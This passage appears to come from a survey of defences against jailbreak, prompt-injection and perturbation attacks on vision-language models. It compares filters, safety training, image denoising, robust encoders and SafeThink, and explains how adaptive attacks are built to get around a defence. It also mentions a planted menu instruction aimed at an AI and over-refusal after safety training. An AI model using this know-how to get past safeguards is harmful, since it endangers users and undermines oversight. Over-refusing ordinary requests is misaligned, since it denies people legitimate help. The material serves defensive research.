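If an attacker writes a forbidden request in a picture, a defender can extract the words with text-recognition software and run an ordinary text filter on them. Liao and colleagues, who developed the automated attack VERA-V, tested this defence and two others, BlueSuffix and ETA, on Qwen2.5-VL with 50 harmful requests.

BlueSuffix cleans the image, rewrites the user's text and adds a safety suffix written by a trained model. ETA scores the image with CLIP and the model's first answer with a separate model. If both scores indicate danger, ETA adds a short opening that steers the model towards a safer answer, generates several answers and picks the one that best combines safety and relevance.

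| Defence | FigStep | CS-DJ | VERA-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 62% | 80% |
| Text screening | 8% | 50% | 70% |
| BlueSuffix | 12% | 58% | 72% |
| ETA | 14% | 14% | 22% |

Text screening removed more than half of FigStep's successes but few of CS-DJ's or VERA-V's. CS-DJ breaks the request into pieces, and VERA-V puts part of the meaning in a generated picture, so the text a filter can read looks less harmful. BlueSuffix, the closest of the three defences to a prompt-based one, also did little against these two stronger attacks. ETA did best against both, probably because it also checks the answer, but it has to generate several answers whenever it detects danger.

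Text screening also offers little protection against planted instructions. The instruction in the restaurant owner's menu to recommend the soup contains nothing forbidden, so a filter would let it through. To catch it, the filter would have to flag text addressed to an AI system, and it would then also flag a user's harmless screenshot of an article about prompt injection.

Filters that examine the whole image can miss attacks too. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of the inputs from one attack, while two guard models (classifiers trained to spot unsafe content) flagged about 6% to 15% on average.

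In ECSO, the VLM answers the request and then assesses whether its own answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption of the image and answers again from the text alone, which lets the language model's original safety training take effect. Harmless requests normally keep their image, so ECSO should reduce accuracy only slightly in everyday use. But if the model wrongly flags an answer about, say, a medical scan, the second answer can use only the image details in the caption.

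Checking the answer has an advantage over checking the input, because a disguised request may still produce an answer in plain words. On GPT-4o, MLLM-Protector reduced MML's success rate from 56.6% to 0.3%, and ECSO roughly halved it. The choice of classifier matters a great deal, though, since ShieldLM made almost no difference. (The text of *OmniSafeBench-MM* credits ShieldLM with consistently low success rates, but its own results for MML contradict this.)

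QGuard, which examines only the input, did even better against MML. It may have detected the harm behind the disguise or reacted to the attack's unusual format. A filter that blocked every request to decode text in an image would stop MML just as well, but it would also block someone solving a puzzle.

Neither comparison reports how often the defences blocked harmless requests, which can decide whether a filter is usable. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile requests while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 90 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Combining filters catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9%.

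### Safety training with images

Developers can also train a VLM on examples that include images. VLGuard is a training set of safe and unsafe image–text examples with suitable answers. SPA-VL is much larger, with 100,788 examples covering 53 types of harm. Each example has an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one, so the model learns which answer to prefer. According to Ye and colleagues, the SPA-VL study found that more data, more varied answers and a mix of question types made models safer and more capable.

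In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard. FigStep's success rate fell from 15.5% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.2% to 1.2%. This supports the idea that the original refusals failed partly because training had not covered requests in images. The test is less informative about more elaborate attacks, because CS-DJ and MML almost never worked on LLaVA-1.5 even before this training, probably because the model was too weak to put the pieces of a request together or undo its disguise. MML's rate rose from 0.7% to 1.1% after training, too small a change to mean much.

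The same paper tested CoCA, a defence that doesn't require retraining the model. CoCA compares the probabilities the model gives each possible next word with and without a safety instruction, then shifts the model's choices toward the words the instruction made more likely. It reduced HIMRD's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 to 0.3%. CoCA needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so a developer can use it but an outside customer usually can't.

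The main drawback of safety training is that the model may refuse too much. MOSSBench pairs 300 harmless requests with images that could make a model overly cautious, and safety-trained models tended to be more oversensitive on this benchmark. A model trained on many dangerous images paired with refusals may learn to refuse whenever an image contains a knife, even if the user asks how to slice an onion. Training sets therefore also need alarming-looking images paired with helpful answers.

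### Removing noise from the image

Defences against perturbations try to remove the attacker's noise while keeping the image usable. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences against two older attacks and IAU-FOA, which uses surrogate models to compute images meant to make a target model misdescribe them. They used 100 pairs of images and six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

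| Image treatment | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (learned cleaning) | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (learned cleaning) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

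IAU-FOA still worked more than half the time against even the best treatment. Jia and colleagues don't report how the treatments affected the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of a three-by-three block, which removes isolated noise but can blur the small print on a receipt.

The size of the perturbation explains part of the failure. The treatment that reduces brightness levels keeps 16 levels per colour instead of 256. If those 16 levels are evenly spaced, they are 17 apart on the original 0–255 scale, and the treatment rounds each value to the nearest one. Changing a random original value by 1 then alters the rounded result about 6% of the time (1 in 17), while changing it by 16 alters the result about 94% of the time. Rounding would therefore erase most of a very faint perturbation but leave most of one that uses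 the full budget of 16/255.

IAU-FOA varies an image's brightness and colour while computing the perturbation, which probably also helps the attack survive because it favours changes that don't depend on exact pixel values. If part of the perturbation is a faint drawing of the target, as O-Attack's amplified noise suggests, a filter that preserves shapes may preserve the attack too.

Other defences look for signs that someone has altered the image. CIDER removes noise from the image step by step and measures how far the image's meaning moves relative to the user's request. It rejects the input if the shift is large, since that suggests the noise contained a message. In the tests on GPT-4o, CIDER did almost nothing against FigStep or MML, whose written words don't depend on noise. But it stopped most CS-DJ attacks, perhaps because smoothing changes an image more when it is made of many small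 pictures.

Another defence, SmoothVLM, adds random noise to the image to disrupt adversarial patches, which are small areas that an attacker has optimised. Ye and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of such attacks to below 5% on two leading VLMs and recovered up to 95% of the content of harmless images. This result may not hold for IAU-FOA and O-Attack, which can alter every pixel.

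### Training the encoder to resist noise

Instead of cleaning each image, a developer can train a vision encoder to ignore perturbations. FARE does this for CLIP. With V for the original encoder and V′ for the new one, the training goal is:

choose V′ to minimise the largest value of ‖ V′(x + δ) − V(x) ‖² over all δ within the limit ε

At each training step, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the change δ that disturbs the new encoder most. The developer then adjusts the encoder to bring its output for the altered image closer to the original encoder's output for the clean one. Because the outputs stay close to CLIP's, a VLM can use the new encoder without retraining its connector or language model. FARE also needs no labels or captions.

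A later method, Sim-CLIP, trains the encoder to make its outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image point in the same direction. To prevent the encoder from meeting this goal by giving every image the same output, Sim-CLIP holds one of the two outputs fixed during each update. Sim-CLIP+ extends the method to optimised jailbreak images.

Ye and colleagues credit FARE with preserving CLIP's performance on ordinary images, but this also limits what FARE can protect against. A photograph of an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label contains no perturbation, so FARE trains the new encoder to represent the apple and its label just as CLIP does. A robust encoder therefore does nothing by itself to stop typographic attacks, flowcharts or planted instructions, and a platform that faces both these and perturbation attacks needs a separate defence for each kind.

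### Does more reasoning help?

Developers can let a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that this often made its reasoning models more robust to attacks. In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* reported tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, in which more reasoning did not consistently reduce the success of misdescription attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high effort.

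The six-point rise is weak evidence that reasoning makes the attacks more successful. Both rates are whole numbers, so the test may have used 100 pictures, and the difference would then be only six pictures. The paper does show one image that GPT-5.5 described correctly when it answered directly and incorrectly after reasoning at high effort. The stronger result is that most of the attacks still worked even after a large amount of reasoning.

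The two findings are compatible, since OpenAI could not have tested O-Attack or GPT-5.5 in January 2025. How much reasoning helps probably depends on whether the model has enough information to detect the attack. A model that reads an instruction on a menu can infer that it came from the restaurant, not the user. If the encoder has turned a boat into something like a sheep, the language model has much less evidence of the attack, and further reasoning may just add detail to the false scene. Some evidence may remain, because models' outputs often included traces of the original picture. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of attack on the same model at the same levels of reasoning effort.

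Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals. Ghosal and colleagues report that HADES attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time on R1-Onevision, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to reason. Their defence, SafeThink, is designed to restore the refusals while the model reasons.

SafeThink uses a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, to score each step of the model's reasoning. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely", and has the model try again. Steering only the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the answer safe. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the early steps set a plan that the later ones mostly carry out.

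| Method | Average attack success | Accuracy on maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Remove the reasoning (ZeroThink) | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| Shorten the reasoning (LessThink) | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| Start with a fixed safety phrase (ZS-SafePath) | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% |

SafeThink added about 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to the average answer. Removing or shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy by around ten points, and most attacks still worked, so a long chain of reasoning is not the only reason they succeed.

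The wording of the inserted phrase also mattered. Phrases that asked the model to think again without mentioning safety left its reasoning below the safety threshold. Without the safety phrase, generating up to 20 alternatives for a step and choosing the safest also fell short. With it, two alternatives were enough. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the model can still produce safe reasoning but almost never does under attack unless something prompts it. This fits the mixed evidence on reasoning effort, since more thinking won't help much if the model never considers safety.

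These results may somewhat overstate how well SafeThink works. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing, so it may suit those attacks unusually well. The attacks also came from existing collections, whose creators did not know about the defence. The maths questions don't test whether SafeThink makes a model refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

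### Why a failed attack proves little

An attacker who knows about a defence can design an attack to get around it. For a defence D that treats the image before the model M sees it, the attacker includes D in the calculation:

choose δ to minimise Loss( M( D(x + δ), t ), y* )

Here t is the text, y* is the answer the attacker wants, and the usual limit on δ applies. If D adds random noise, the attacker averages the loss over many noise samples. If D rounds the brightness values, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation. Rando and colleagues used the same idea against Chameleon's image conversion. Researchers call an attack tailored to the defence an adaptive attack. To test a safety instruction in the same way, an attacker would compute the image with that instruction in the prompt.

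Tests with existing attacks therefore show only the least that an attacker can achieve. Let S be the set of all changes an attacker may make, for instance every perturbation within 16/255. The true vulnerability is the share of images for which at least one change in S works:

true vulnerability = (1/n) × Σ max over δ in S of J( response to xᵢ + δ )

J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A test with a particular attack tries one change, δᵢ, on each image:

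measured success rate = (1/n) × Σ J( response to xᵢ + δᵢ )

Because δᵢ belongs to S, the measured rate can't exceed the true rate, provided the judge makes no mistakes. If an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 images, at least 20 are vulnerable, and the other 80 may or may not be. A defender who runs several attacks can count an image as vulnerable if any of them works, which raises the lower bound but gives no upper bound.

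With the same surrogate models and pixel budget, O-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 more than twice as often as M-Attack did. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.4 only with M-Attack would have missed most of the weakness. *One Attack to Fool Them All* also argues that attacks that transfer poorly can make the risk look much smaller than it is.

Defences can look better than they are for the same reason. In Jia and colleagues' tests, DISCO removed 53% of M-Attack-V2's successes but only 31% of IAU-FOA's. Neither attack was designed to get past DISCO, so an attack computed with DISCO included might do even better.

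### What access to the weights adds

White-box tests usually give a tighter bound on a model's robustness because the tester can follow the gradient through the real model and its defences, rather than relying on an image made on another model to transfer. White-box attacks have made models output exact sentences with much smaller changes to the image than surrogate attacks need to get roughly the intended subject across. A developer who tested a model only with transferred images could mistake poor transfer for robustness.

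This mistake would be most serious for a model with public weights, since attackers can run the white-box attack themselves. For a closed model, the difference between the white-box and black-box rates indicates how much protection comes from keeping the weights secret. That protection could disappear if the weights leaked and could shrink as attackers find better surrogates.

Defenders also need white-box attacks to build some defences. FARE and Sim-CLIP both run PGD on the encoder during training, and RADAR used PGD to make a set of 4,000 examples for detecting hostile images. Access to a model's internal numbers also let researchers trace failed transfer to the connector and correct the shift that an image causes in a model's representation of a request.

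A white-box test can still miss weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues' text attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, even with full access to the model. A defence can also block the gradient without making the model any safer, so that PGD fails where another method would succeed. A white-box result is therefore also a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, and how tight that bound is depends on the strength of the attack.

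### What only a test of the whole service can measure

A commercial assistant may resize the image, filter the request, add hidden instructions and check the model's answer. Black-box tests measure the model and these steps together, and they are the only option for outside researchers testing a closed product.

These extra layers can change the result completely. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude's service blocked every request, so the test could not show how the model itself would have responded. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in far fewer scenarios once the company added its safeguards. A white-box test of the model alone would therefore have greatly overstated the risk to customers.

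A white-box test of one model can also miss problems that arise when a service combines several models. Most of the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 came from requests that a filter had sent to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A tester with full access to Fable 5.1's weights, but not to the rest of the service, would have missed them.
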